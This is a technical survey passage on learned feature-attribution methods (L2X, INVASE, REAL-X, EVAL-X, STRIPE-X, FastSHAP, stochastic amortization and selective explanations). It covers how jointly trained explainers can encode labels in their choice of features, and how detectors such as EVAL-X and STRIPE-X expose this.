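Researchers have continued to search for masks image by image as an alternative to training an explainer. Karimzadeh, Alonso and colleagues (2025) report in *Extremal Contours* that masks with a free value for every pixel are still often fragmented and overfitted. They instead describe the region by one smooth closed outline and use the classifier's gradients to adjust it, under a preserve-and-delete objective much like Dabkowski and Gal's.

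## Feature selectors that encode the answer: L2X, INVASE and REAL-X

A masking model learns from the target model's responses to partly hidden photographs, which may be unreliable because the target model never saw such images in training. Selectors such as L2X avoid this problem by training a second network, the predictor, to recover the target model's output from partial inputs. But because the selector and predictor train together, the selector can learn to encode the answer in its choice of features, and the predictor can learn to decode it. Researchers took about three years to describe this failure.

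### How L2X chooses features

Chen, Song and colleagues (2018) presented L2X in *Learning to Explain: An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Model Interpretation*. (Barkan and colleagues' later paper on LTX has the same main title but describes a different method.) The user sets a number $k$, and for each input the selector chooses a set $S$ of $k$ features. Its training goal is to maximise the mutual information between the chosen features $X_S$ and the target model's output $Y$, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The uncertainty about $Y$ before anyone sees a feature is the same for every selector, so it enters only as a constant:

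$$I(X_S; Y) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log P(Y \mid X_S)\big] + \text{const}$$

The best selector therefore picks the features from which the target model's output is most predictable.

The probability $P(Y \mid X_S)$ is hard to compute, because it requires averaging the target model's output over everything the hidden features might have been. L2X puts a trained predictor $q$ in its place. No predictor can do better on average than the true probabilities, so

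$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(Y \mid X_S)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(Y \mid X_S)\big]$$

with equality only when $q$ matches $P$. This is a variational bound: L2X cannot maximise the left side directly, so it raises the right side, by improving either the predictor or the selection. One network serves as the predictor for every possible subset. It receives the whole input with zeros in place of the unselected features, and those zeros also reveal which features the selector left out.

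The last obstacle is that a choice of features is all or nothing, so it has no gradient to follow. Trying every choice is hopeless, since there are about $2.6 \times 10^{19}$ ways to pick ten words from a 400-word review. L2X uses the Concrete relaxation, also called the Gumbel-softmax trick. The selector gives each feature $i$ a probability $p_i$, the method adds random noise $G_i$ to its logarithm, and a softmax turns the results into weights:

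$$C_i = \frac{\exp\{(\log p_i + G_i)/\tau\}}{\sum_j \exp\{(\log p_j + G_j)/\tau\}}$$

At a low temperature $\tau$ (Chen and colleagues used 0.1), almost all the weight falls on one feature, so $C$ is a soft version of drawing a single feature at random. L2X draws $k$ such vectors, takes the largest weight each feature received, and multiplies the input by the resulting vector $V$. Every step now has a gradient, and both networks can train together on

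$$\max_{\theta, \alpha}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_y f_y(X)\, \log q_\alpha\big(y \mid V_\theta \odot X\big)\Big]$$

where $f_y$ is the target model's probability for class $y$, and $\theta$ and $\alpha$ are the parameters of the selector and the predictor. To explain a new input, the selector runs once, without noise, and returns the $k$ features with the largest weights.

### L2X against gradients, LIME and SHAP

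Chen and colleagues compared L2X with five methods that need no training: the absolute gradient, gradient × input, LIME, Kernel SHAP (a sampling version of SHAP) and DeepLIFT (which passes contributions back through the network layer by layer). They generated four datasets from known formulas and trained a neural network on each. For each of 10,000 inputs per dataset, they recorded the median rank each method gave to the features in the formula. If the formula uses four features, the best possible median is 2.5.

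| Dataset | What determines the label | Best methods |
|---|---|---|
| XOR | product of two features | L2X, DeepLIFT, SHAP |
| Orange skin | sum of four squared features | all close to optimal, L2X and LIME the most consistent |
| Nonlinear additive | four features, each through its own curve | L2X |
| Switch | one feature decides which four others count | L2X |

The gradient probably does poorly on the first dataset because the derivative of $x_1 x_2$ with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$. It therefore ranks the first feature low whenever the second is near zero.

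Chen and colleagues gave L2X some help by setting $k$ to the true number of relevant features and running LIME and SHAP with their default number of samples. They scored the explanations against the formula that generated the labels, although a network can rely on something slightly different. They argued from the networks' low error rates that the networks had learned the right features. Even with these reservations, the comparison with gradients and LIME is meaningful, and L2X was best or joint best on all four datasets.

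L2X was also the fastest at producing explanations. LIME and Kernel SHAP run the target model thousands of times for each input and took much longer than L2X to explain 10,000 inputs, even with L2X's training time included.

### What crowd workers could tell from ten words

Chen and colleagues tested L2X on real data using film reviews from IMDB. The first target model was a convolutional network that classified reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy, and L2X selected ten words from each review. When the target model received only those ten words, with zeros in place of the rest, it gave the same label as for the full review more than 90% of the time.

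Online workers hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk then guessed the sentiment of 500 reviews from the ten words alone. They matched the target model's label for 84.4% of the reviews. In another study, cited by Chen and colleagues, people who read the entire review matched it 83.3% of the time. For a second target model, which processed reviews sentence by sentence, L2X selected one sentence. Given only that sentence, the model kept its original label just under 85% of the time, and the workers matched that label 77.4% of the time.

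The crowd test covered only L2X, so it gives no evidence that people learn more from L2X than from gradients or LIME. The 1.1-point lead over full reviews is small, and the workers judged some selections neutral, which the calculation counted as neither positive nor negative. Ten words can also be easier to classify than a mixed review because the selector kept only the words that agree with the model's verdict, which makes the verdict look more obvious than it was.

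The target model's own scores are more reassuring, because it was never trained with the selector and so could not have learned to infer the label from which features the selector chose. In a third experiment, on images of the handwritten digits 3 and 8, the target model gave 95.8% of the images the same label from only 4 of 49 patches as from the full image. At these budgets, the selected features seem to have carried real evidence.

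### One pixel, ten digits

In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) tried L2X with a much smaller budget on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, each 28 pixels square. When L2X selected only one pixel per image ($k = 1$), its predictor named the right digit 96.0% of the time. A single pixel can't show which of ten digits a person wrote, and some of the selected pixels were black background.

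The selector sees the whole image, so it can recognise the digit and then select a location that stands for it, such as one spot for every 3 and another for every 8. The predictor only has to learn which location goes with which digit. Telling ten digits apart takes $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits, and a choice among 784 pixels can carry $\log_2 784 \approx 9.6$ bits, so the location of one selected pixel can identify the digit even if that pixel is always blank.

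Jethani and colleagues proved that the training objective favours encoding. Their first lemma assumes that the input fully determines the label, that there are at least as many features as classes, and that the objective's penalty grows with every extra feature selected. Under these conditions, a selector and predictor trained together will select at most one feature per input at the optimum, because selecting more would increase the penalty without improving the prediction. Since the lemma describes the best possible solution, training for longer or with a better optimiser brings the selector closer to encoding.

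A further lemma extends the argument to uncertain labels. The predictor can treat each pattern of selected features as an index into a list of label probabilities, so that one pattern might stand for "80% a 4, 20% a 9". Selecting at most two of the 784 pixels gives 307,721 possible patterns, enough to encode these probabilities very precisely.

### Features that only choose a branch

A selector can also leave out a feature that matters to every prediction. Jethani and colleagues give the example of hospital patients with chest pain. Doctors use a blood test for troponin, a sign of heart injury, to decide where to look next. If the result is abnormal, a heart scan is the best guide to the patient's chance of survival. If it is normal, the cause may lie elsewhere and a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector can show the predictor the heart scan for some patients and the X-ray for others,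 and never show the troponin result. The predictor can infer the result from which image it receives.

Troponin is a *control flow feature* here, meaning it only decides which other features count. The relevant lemma applies when labels follow a decision tree and each branch ends in a rule with its own distinct set of features. If training penalizes extra features, the jointly trained pair does best by selecting the features in the final rule and omitting those that only decided the branch. A reader of the explanation would conclude that troponin was irrelevant, although it affected every case.

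The switch dataset in Chen and colleagues' comparison contains such a feature, but their score, the median rank of the relevant features, could not reveal its omission. Five of the ten features are relevant to each input, the switch and four others. If a method ranks the four others first and the switch last, the five ranks are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. Their median is 3, the same as for a perfect ranking.

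### EVAL-X and REAL-X

As a remedy, Jethani and colleagues propose a predictor trained without the selector's choices. EVAL-X trains a network on inputs from which each feature is randomly removed with probability one half. Because the removals don't depend on the label, the network can't learn to infer the label from which features are missing. After ideal training, it gives the correct label probabilities for any subset of features. The evaluator then runs the network on the features that a selector chose and records its accuracy.

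To check EVAL-X, Jethani and colleagues trained 2,048 separate models on synthetic data with 11 features, one model for every possible subset of the features. EVAL-X's scores were slightly lower than those of the separate models. REAL-X ranked first under both evaluations on all three datasets, but the order of L2X and INVASE differed between the evaluations on one dataset.

INVASE, which Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar published in 2019, is the other main selector in this comparison. L2X has a fixed budget, while INVASE gives each feature its own probability of selection and pays a penalty $\lambda$ for every feature it keeps, so the number can vary from one input to the next. It still trains the selector and predictor together. REAL-X, Jethani and colleagues' own method, keeps INVASE's selector objective but trains the predictor on random subsets, as EVAL-X does:

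$$\text{predictor:}\quad \max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{r \sim \text{coin flips}}\big[\log q_\theta(y \mid x_r)\big]$$

$$\text{selector:}\quad \max_\beta\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \text{selector}}\big[\log q_\theta(y \mid x_s) - \lambda\,|s|\big]$$

The selector can only influence the second line. If it encodes the answer in its selections, the predictor never learns to decode it. To check that any gains came from this change, Jethani and colleagues also built BASE-X, which optimises the same way as REAL-X but trains its two networks jointly.

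| Method on MNIST | Accuracy of its own predictor (%) | Accuracy under EVAL-X (%) |
|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 |
| L2X | 96.0 | 11.4 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 |
| BASE-X | 92.8 | 56.9 |

L2X's score dropped to about the level of guessing. BASE-X marked some 1s and 7s by selecting a few pixels or none at all. INVASE's low score may be due to poor optimisation rather than encoding, since it selected much the same pixels for every digit. REAL-X selected pixels along the strokes of the digit or in places that distinguish one digit from another.

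The methods had unequal feature budgets, however. For each one, Jethani and colleagues chose the fewest features that kept the accuracy of its own predictor within 5% of that of a network trained on whole images. L2X met this threshold with one pixel because its selector could encode the digit in the choice of pixel, even though one pixel's value isn't enough to identify a digit. The 11.4% result proves that L2X's training goal can reward a worthless explanation, but it is weak evidence about L2X with a budget of 50 pixels. EVAL-X also closely matches REAL-X's training goal, because both train their predictors in the same way. REAL-X still lost 7 points when EVAL-X replaced its own predictor in the evaluation, so its selector may have exploited quirks of the predictor it trained with.

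### Synthetic data and a ranking by radiologists

The lemma about branches was tested on three synthetic datasets, each with 11 features. The sign of the last feature determines which of two formulas produces the label. The ranges below cover all three datasets.

| Measure (%) | REAL-X | L2X | INVASE | BASE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often it selected the switching feature | 100 | 24.3–61.5 | 37.6–47.2 | 24.5–35.0 |
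| Share of relevant features selected | 93.5–98.4 | 78.5–81.1 | 80.4–86.3 | 75.6–84.7 |
| Share of selected features that were irrelevant | 2.6–10.7 | 19.0–22.0 | 1.1–3.1 | 1.1–1.6 |

REAL-X always selected the switch, but it also selected a somewhat larger number of irrelevant features than INVASE or BASE-X. According to the lemma, the jointly trained methods should never select the switch. INVASE and L2X sometimes did, which Jethani and colleagues attribute to incomplete optimisation in INVASE and to L2X being allowed more features than it needed.

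Omitting the switching feature barely changed EVAL-X's accuracy. On the first dataset, REAL-X scored 68.6% and BASE-X 68.5%, although BASE-X had left out that feature for about two inputs in three. EVAL-X was much less sensitive to a missing switching feature than to a blank pixel used to encode a digit.

The last experiment used 5,600 chest X-rays, about half of them from patients with an enlarged heart, which doctors diagnose from the heart's outline and its width relative to the chest. A network trained on whole images was 78.0% accurate. With ten selected squares, L2X's own predictor was 75.0% accurate, but EVAL-X was only 54.0% accurate on the same squares. The corresponding figures for BASE-X were 74.3% and 51.7%. REAL-X had higher accuracy under EVAL-X than the other three methods. Two radiologists then viewed the selections for 50 X-rays in random order and ranked the four methods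 by whether the selected regions gave enough information for a diagnosis. The average ranks were 1.08 for REAL-X, 2.29 for BASE-X, 2.85 for INVASE and 3.57 for L2X.

The preference is decisive, but it comes from only two people and measures plausibility. The question also favours a method that shows more of the heart. Faithfulness is hardly an issue here, because training in these experiments used the true labels, so the methods explained the data rather than a separate target model.

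REAL-X outperformed other learned selectors, the only methods the experiments compared it with. Jethani and colleagues left out gradients, citing Hooker and colleagues' finding that they are often no better than random, and left out LIME because they considered it slow and dependent on unfamiliar inputs.

### Codes that survive retraining

ROAR, the benchmark that retrains a network on altered images, can't reliably detect a selector that encodes the answer, because the retrained network can learn the code, just as L2X's predictor could. If the selector always chooses the same spot for a 3, a network trained on those selections will learn that the spot means 3. It will then predict the digit accurately, and the benchmark will rate the selected pixels as informative. EVAL-X avoids this problem by training on randomly chosen subsets of pixels.

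Another approach is to make it harder for the predictor to read the answer encoded in the selection. *Explainability as statistical inference* (Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues, 2023) shows that L2X, INVASE and REAL-X are all versions of one statistical model with four parts: a selector, a predictor, a limit on how much to select, and a rule for removing features. It identifies the removal rule as the common weakness, because all three methods replace removed features with zeros, which a predictor can easily detect.

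Senetaire and colleagues instead approximate the removal rule that Covert and colleagues favour by filling each gap several times with values drawn from a generative model and averaging the predictions. Realistic values disguise which features are missing, so the choice of features is less likely to encode the answer. In their experiments, this produced more plausible selections, both on standard benchmarks and on new datasets for which they knew the correct selection.

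### Attributions that leak the label

Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, found a related problem in methods that have no selector. LIME, SHAP, Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and FastSHAP explain one class at a time. An explanation for "will be readmitted to hospital" gives low scores to the evidence against readmission, so that evidence is lost if the evaluator keeps only the highest-scoring features. In their example, a discharge note says a patient "denies chest pain", and the full note implies a 55% chance of readmission. Without "denies", the chance may appear to be 80%.

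If a method explains the true label, it uses that label to select features, so the top features can predict the label better than the entire input does. This is called *label leakage*. Explaining the model's predicted class instead removes the leak on average, because the explanation then depends only on the input. For particular inputs, the explanation can still make the predicted class look more likely than it is.

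Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath tested ten methods on electrocardiograms, retina photographs and hospital discharge notes, using a network trained on random subsets of the input features as the evaluator. When the explanations used the true label, many of the class-by-class methods scored higher than the evaluator did on full inputs. Part of the excess could come from an imperfect evaluator, but the excess was much smaller for two methods that provably cannot leak on average, which suggests that leakage was the main cause.

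The study also compares REAL-X with gradients and LIME, which the 2021 experiments did not do. For the scores below, the class-by-class methods explained the predicted class. Each score is the evaluator's average log-probability for the true label as it receives more of the top features, so values closer to zero are better.

| Method | Heart signals | Retina photographs | Discharge notes |
|---|---|---|---|
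| REAL-X | −0.068 | −1.879 | training failed |
| Grad-CAM | −0.069 | −1.988 | not tested |
| Integrated gradients | −0.128 | −1.443 | −0.635 |
| SmoothGrad | −0.130 | −1.718 | −0.634 |
| LIME | −0.095 | −1.594 | −0.614 |
| SHAP | −0.097 | −1.598 | −0.615 |

REAL-X ranked first of the ten methods on heart signals, but its lead over Grad-CAM was far smaller than the uncertainty in either score. On retina photographs it ranked ninth, behind LIME and both input-gradient methods. On discharge notes it failed to train under five different settings. The evaluator resembled REAL-X's own predictor, which if anything favoured REAL-X. REAL-X had outperformed other selectors in 2021, but it showed no general advantage over gradients and LIME in these tests.

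### A definition of encoding

Up to this point, researchers had recognised encoding by example, and EVAL-X was the main defence against it. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) showed how explanations could encode the label without being detected. It built explanations of film reviews from words generally associated with the predicted label, using no other information from the model. With ten words per review, these explanations reached 83.7% accuracy under EVAL-X, high enough to avoid being flagged as encoding.

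Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, supplied a formal definition. Let $E_S$ be the event that the explainer selects exactly the features $S$. The explanation is encoding if, with some probability above zero, it produces a selection for which

$$P(y \mid x_S,\; E_S) \;\neq\; P(y \mid x_S)$$

An explainer encodes the answer when the fact that it selected certain features gives information about the label beyond what the values of those features give. This can happen only if the selection depends on features the explainer does not show. An explainer that always selects the same features therefore never encodes the answer, even if its explanations are poor.

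Puli and colleagues sort the known examples into three types. In position-based encoding, the location of the selected input conveys the label, as with L2X's single pixel. In prediction-based encoding, the explainer selects a value that suggests the right label for the wrong reason. For example, it detects that a reviewer called the film "not great" but selects the word "terrible", which described the reviewer's day. In marginal encoding, the explainer omits a switch such as troponin.

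In the paper's example, the features are three fair coin flips $a$, $b$ and $c$. The label equals $a$ 90% of the time if $c = 1$, and equals $b$ 90% of the time if $c = 0$. Suppose the explainer shows only $a$ when $c = 1$ and only $b$ when $c = 0$. A person who knows only that $a = 1$ should put the probability of label 1 at 70%, the average of 90% (if $c = 1$) and 50% (if $c = 0$). A person who also knows that the explainer chose to show $a$ can work out that $c = 1$ and raise the probability to 90%. The explanation is encoding because the extra 20 percentage points come from the explainer's choice of feature.

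ROAR can't detect this. Removing the selected flip from every example leaves two flips that are unrelated to the label, so the selection gets ROAR's best possible score. Puli and colleagues prove that FRESH, a benchmark for text, can't detect it either.

EVAL-X is a partial safeguard. Puli and colleagues call it a weak detector because they prove that an explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score is never encoding. A strong detector would rank every non-encoding explanation above every encoding one. They construct a strong detector, STRIPE-X, by subtracting a penalty from the EVAL-X score. The penalty is the information that the choice of features gives about the label beyond their values, multiplied by a constant (20 in their experiments). The scores for the three coins are as follows, where higher is better.

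| What the explainer shows | Encoding? | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c$, and whichever of $a$ and $b$ counts | no | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| only whichever of $a$ and $b$ counts | yes | −0.44 | −2.48 |
| always $a$ | no | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| always $c$ | no | −0.69 | −0.69 |

When explanations can include two features, EVAL-X ranks the non-encoding explanation in the first row highest. When they can include only one, it ranks the encoding explanation above both non-encoding alternatives. REAL-X trains against the same kind of predictor, so it should make the same error. Puli and colleagues confirmed this on simulated data with a switch, where REAL-X, limited to one feature, produced the encoding explanation for at least 80% of inputs.

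An image version of the test used four patches, where the colour of one patch determined which of two animal photographs supplied the label "cat" or "dog". Limited to one patch, REAL-X selected the correct photograph and hid the colour on every image. That explanation scored −0.41 under EVAL-X, better than the −0.61 for a non-encoding explainer that always showed the same photograph. STRIPE-X reversed the order, scoring REAL-X's explanation −0.87 and the non-encoding one −0.61. The one-patch limit is partly responsible, since no single patch can show both the colour and the animal. In the 2021 experiments, which penalised REAL-X for each feature it selected but set no fixed limit, it selected the switch feature every time.

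Language models can also produce explanations that encode the answer. Puli and colleagues gave Llama 3 short reviews containing one adjective for the writer's day and one for the film, followed by a sentence that either kept the adjectives as they were or told the reader to swap them. They asked the model for the sentiment and for every word it had based the sentiment on. On more than 70% of the reviews, the model listed the adjective that applied to the film but left out the sentence that determined which one did. The explanations had a STRIPE-X score of −2.78, whereas any non-encoding explanation would have scored at least −0.69.

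The definition covers any method that returns a subset of features, including LIME and Shapley rankings cut off after the top few. Of the existing methods, Puli and colleagues tested only REAL-X and Llama 3, but the three coins show that gradients and erasure are not exempt. The probability of label 1 can be written as

$$f(a, b, c) = 0.1 + 0.8\,\big[\,c\,a + (1 - c)\,b\,\big]$$

When $a = b = 1$ and $c = 1$, the derivative is 0.8 for $a$ and zero for the other two features. When $c = 0$, it is 0.8 for $b$ and zero for the other two. Gradient × input and erasure to zero give the same scores. At these inputs, all three methods credit the flip that affects the output and give the switch a score of zero, as a trained selector would. But no predictor is trained alongside them, so nothing pushes them to go further and use a blank pixel to signal a digit.

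## FastSHAP: learning to output Shapley values

L2X and INVASE can meet their training goal with a worthless explanation. FastSHAP is trained to output the Shapley values of an input's features, and each input has only one correct set of these values. Researchers can therefore measure FastSHAP's error when the correct values are feasible to compute. But a low error doesn't show that Shapley values describe the target model well.

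### The Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's payoff among the players. In an explanation, the features are the players, and the payoff $v(S)$ is the target model's output when only the features in $S$ are present and a removal rule fills in the rest. Suppose the features join one at a time, in some order, and each gets credit for the change it causes. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

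$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $d$ features, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before feature $i$.

For the earlier function $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ at the input $(1, 1)$, with removed features set to zero, the payoff is 0 for the empty set and 1 for each of the other three subsets. Whichever feature is added first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the second adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature a Shapley value of 0.5.

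This formula is the only one with all four of the following properties. The scores add up to the total change $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, a property called efficiency. Interchangeable features get equal scores. A feature that never changes the payoff gets zero. If two games are added together, each feature's score in the combined game is the sum of its scores in the two games. However, the formula can take a lot of computation because it uses the payoff of every subset of features. A table with 12 columns has 4,096 subsets, and an image cut into 196 patches has about $10^{59}$.

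### KernelSHAP: a regression for each input

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, estimates Shapley values with the kind of regression that LIME uses, on random subsets of the features:

$$\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{S \sim p}\Big[\big(v(S) - v(\emptyset) - \textstyle\sum_{i \in S}\phi_i\big)^2\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i \phi_i = v(N) - v(\emptyset)$$

$$p(S) \propto \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

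LIME lets the user choose the weights, while KernelSHAP fixes them at $p(S)$. With these weights, the solution over all subsets is exactly the Shapley values. Subsets that are nearly empty or nearly complete get the most weight. With four features, for example, a subset of one or three features gets twice the weight of a subset of two.

In the two-feature example, the only partial subsets are $\{x_1\}$ and $\{x_2\}$. Both have the same weight and a payoff of 1, so KernelSHAP minimises $(1-\phi_1)^2 + (1-\phi_2)^2$ subject to $\phi_1 + \phi_2 = 1$. The solution is $(0.5, 0.5)$. Without the constraint it would be $(1, 1)$, which fits both subsets perfectly but adds up to twice the output.

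KernelSHAP has to solve a new regression for every input and every class.

### One network for all inputs

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, a paper that shares three authors with the one on REAL-X, trained a single network on KernelSHAP's regression loss, averaged over all inputs $x$ and classes $y$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\,\mathbb{E}_{S \sim p}\Big[\big(v_{x,y}(S) - v_{x,y}(\emptyset) - \textstyle\sum_{i \in S}\phi_i(x, y; \theta)\big)^2\Big]$$

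Each training step draws an input, a class and a random subset of features. It adds up the explainer's scores for those features, compares the total with the change in the model's output that the subset produces, and adjusts the explainer to reduce the difference. Training therefore doesn't require known Shapley values. Jethani and colleagues proved that the explainer with the lowest possible loss outputs exact Shapley values, given enough data, a flexible enough network and a constraint on the sum of the scores. The explainer can't reduce its loss by encoding the prediction in a choice of features, because the subsets are drawn at random.

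A correction after the network's last layer enforces the constraint by spreading any shortfall or excess evenly over the features:

$$\phi_i^{\text{eff}} = \phi_i + \frac{1}{d}\Big(v(N) - v(\emptyset) - \sum_j \phi_j\Big)$$

If the network returned $(0.7, 0.5)$ for the two-feature example, the sum would be 1.2 instead of 1. The correction subtracts 0.1 from each score, giving $(0.6, 0.4)$, and the distance from the true values falls from 0.2 to 0.14. The correction never increases that distance. On census data, the average error was 0.050 without the correction, 0.041 with it applied only after training, and 0.023 with it applied during training as well.

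To compute $v(S)$, the method needs predictions from incomplete inputs. FastSHAP works with any removal rule, but its default is a surrogate, a second network that learns to reproduce the target model's output on the full input from the visible features alone:

$$\min_\beta\; \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_S\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(f(x)\,\big\|\,p_{\text{surr}}(y \mid x_S; \beta)\big)\Big]$$

The term $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the surrogate's class probabilities are from the target model's. After ideal training, the surrogate averages $f$ over plausible values of the hidden features, which is the removal rule that *Explaining by Removing* recommends.

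Jethani and colleagues first checked the explainer's accuracy on four tabular datasets with 12 to 96 features, using KernelSHAP run to convergence as the reference. On three of the datasets, ordinary KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 model runs per input to match FastSHAP's accuracy, and the most efficient sampling method needed 200 to 500. Sampling methods keep improving with more runs, while a trained explainer's error stays fixed, so sampling is still better for someone who needs a few very accurate explanations.

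### Image experiments

The image experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes, and Imagenette, which contains 13,394 photographs from ten ImageNet classes. The target models were ResNet-50 networks. FastSHAP divided each image into a 14 × 14 grid and gave each square a score for every class.

The gradient baselines were Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. KernelSHAP replaced hidden squares with zeros, while KernelSHAP-S used a surrogate model. The other baselines were DeepSHAP, a faster approximation of Shapley values for neural networks, and CXPlain, a learned explainer with a different target. The comparison did not include LIME itself, occlusion or RISE.

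Exact Shapley values were infeasible to compute for images, so Jethani and colleagues scored the explanations with variants of deletion and insertion, called exclusion (lower is better) and inclusion (higher is better). Both use an evaluation network trained on random partial images, as in EVAL-X. The curves show how often, over 1,000 images, this network still predicted the target model's original label.

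| Method | CIFAR-10 exclusion | CIFAR-10 inclusion | Imagenette exclusion | Imagenette inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| KernelSHAP-S | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
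| CXPlain | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

FastSHAP beat integrated gradients and SmoothGrad on both inclusion and exclusion, on both datasets. It also had the best exclusion scores overall, but on Imagenette it led Grad-CAM by only 0.01, and the confidence intervals overlapped. When the curves tracked the log-odds of the predicted class instead of the label, Grad-CAM had a slightly better exclusion score on Imagenette (7.77 against 7.98, where lower is better). KernelSHAP-S had the best inclusion scores on both datasets. Jethani and colleagues argue that FastSHAP is the most versatile method because it is the only one that does well on both measures.

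The test probably favours methods with a surrogate, since the surrogate and the evaluation network learn almost the same task. On CIFAR-10, replacing zeros with the surrogate in KernelSHAP improved exclusion by 0.10 and inclusion by 0.08, with no change to the regression. FastSHAP's lead over Grad-CAM on CIFAR-10 exclusion was also 0.10, so some of that lead may come from the removal rule rather than from training an explainer.

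FastSHAP and KernelSHAP-S estimate the same Shapley values. If both had been accurate, their exclusion scores on CIFAR-10 would have been nearly equal, but they differ by 0.12. At least one must have been substantially inaccurate, and the experiment can't show which. The image version of FastSHAP left out the correction to the sum, but this is unlikely to explain the difference. For a perfectly trained network, the correction would add the same constant to every feature's attribution and leave the ranking unchanged.

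FastSHAP explained 1,000 images in 0.04 minutes. Grad-CAM took 0.3 to 0.4 minutes, integrated gradients 0.9, SmoothGrad about 1, and KernelSHAP-S 460 minutes on CIFAR-10 and 586 on Imagenette. But FastSHAP first needed 694 minutes of training on CIFAR-10 and 146 on Imagenette. With both methods' training included, FastSHAP takes less total time than KernelSHAP-S after about 720 CIFAR-10 images or 125 Imagenette images. It takes less total time than Grad-CAM only after about two million CIFAR-10 images. Speed is therefore a good reason to choose FastSHAP over KernelSHAP, but rarely over gradient methods.

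### Training on noisy targets

FastSHAP has its own loss because exact Shapley values for a whole training set would take too much computation. *Stochastic Amortization* (Covert, Kim and colleagues, 2024) showed that ordinary regression also works when the targets are inaccurate estimates that take little computation, as long as they are right on average.

The two-feature example shows why. A very cheap estimate of its Shapley values tries a single random order of the features. The result is $(1, 0)$ if $x_1$ comes first and $(0, 1)$ if $x_2$ does, each with probability one half. Both are wrong. A network that outputs $(a, b)$ and trains on squared error has an expected loss of

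$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(a-1)^2 + b^2\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[a^2 + (b-1)^2\big]$$

The minimum is at $a = b = 0.5$, which are the exact Shapley values. The remaining loss of 0.5 comes from the noise in the targets, and no network can remove it. In general, when the estimates are unbiased,

$$\text{loss on noisy targets} = \text{loss on exact targets} + \text{variance of the noise}$$

The variance does not depend on the network, so both losses have the same minimum, and more noise only slows training. Bias is more harmful because more data does not correct it. If the estimator always put $x_1$ first, every target would be $(1, 0)$, and the network would learn that answer. In practice each training image has only one noisy target, so the network must average out the noise across similar images.

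Covert and colleagues tested this on Imagenette with a vision transformer and 196 patches per image. They computed reference values for 100 images by running KernelSHAP with a million samples on each. An explainer trained on targets from 512 samples was about as accurate as KernelSHAP with 20,000. With the same total computation, including training, the explainer had a lower error than KernelSHAP even when the dataset had only 250 images.

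Results with a third estimator, SGD-Shapley, confirmed that bias matters more than noise. It often had the lowest squared error of the three estimators tested, but because it is biased, explainers trained on its outputs were worse than the outputs themselves.

FastSHAP and stochastic amortization had similar errors when given the same amount of compute, with FastSHAP slightly ahead at the largest amount. Stochastic amortization's main advantage is simplicity. It was harder to apply to LIME, whose attributions are tiny for most images and large for a few. The explainer lowered its squared error by fitting the few images with large attributions, but it ranked the patches of a typical image less accurately than the noisy targets did. When each target was rescaled to the same length, the explainer improved modestly on the noisy targets. These experiments measured only the distance from reference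 attributions and had no gradient baseline.

### Finding the inputs an explainer gets wrong

A learned explainer can have a low average error and still produce some very bad explanations. *Selective Explanations* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon, 2024) gives the example of a restaurant review that a language model classified as negative. The learned explainer credited the words "Better than" and missed "not amazing", which the reference Shapley values highlighted.

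Their method first predicts which inputs the explainer will handle badly. One way is to train the explainer several times from different random starting points and measure how much the versions disagree. Another is to train a further network to predict the explainer's error, with sampled Shapley estimates standing in for the exact values. The user decides what fraction of inputs can keep the fast explanation. For the others, the method runs a sampling estimator and mixes the two results:

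$$\text{explanation} = \lambda \cdot \text{learned} + (1 - \lambda) \cdot \text{sampled}$$

It sorts inputs into groups by predicted error and fits a separate $\lambda$ for each group on held-out data.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested the method on two tabular datasets and two text classifiers. The table below gives the explainer's mean squared error on all inputs and on the half the method rated most reliable.

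| Dataset | All inputs | Most reliable half |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (income, 12 features) | 0.014 | 0.003 |
| News (article sharing, 58 features) | 0.032 | 0.025 |
| Yelp (review sentiment) | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Toxigen (toxic text) | 0.032 | 0.007 |

The errors were very uneven on Adult and Toxigen, where the reliable half of the inputs had less than a quarter of the average error. On both text datasets, sorting the inputs by the network's predicted errors worked almost as well as sorting them by their actual errors.

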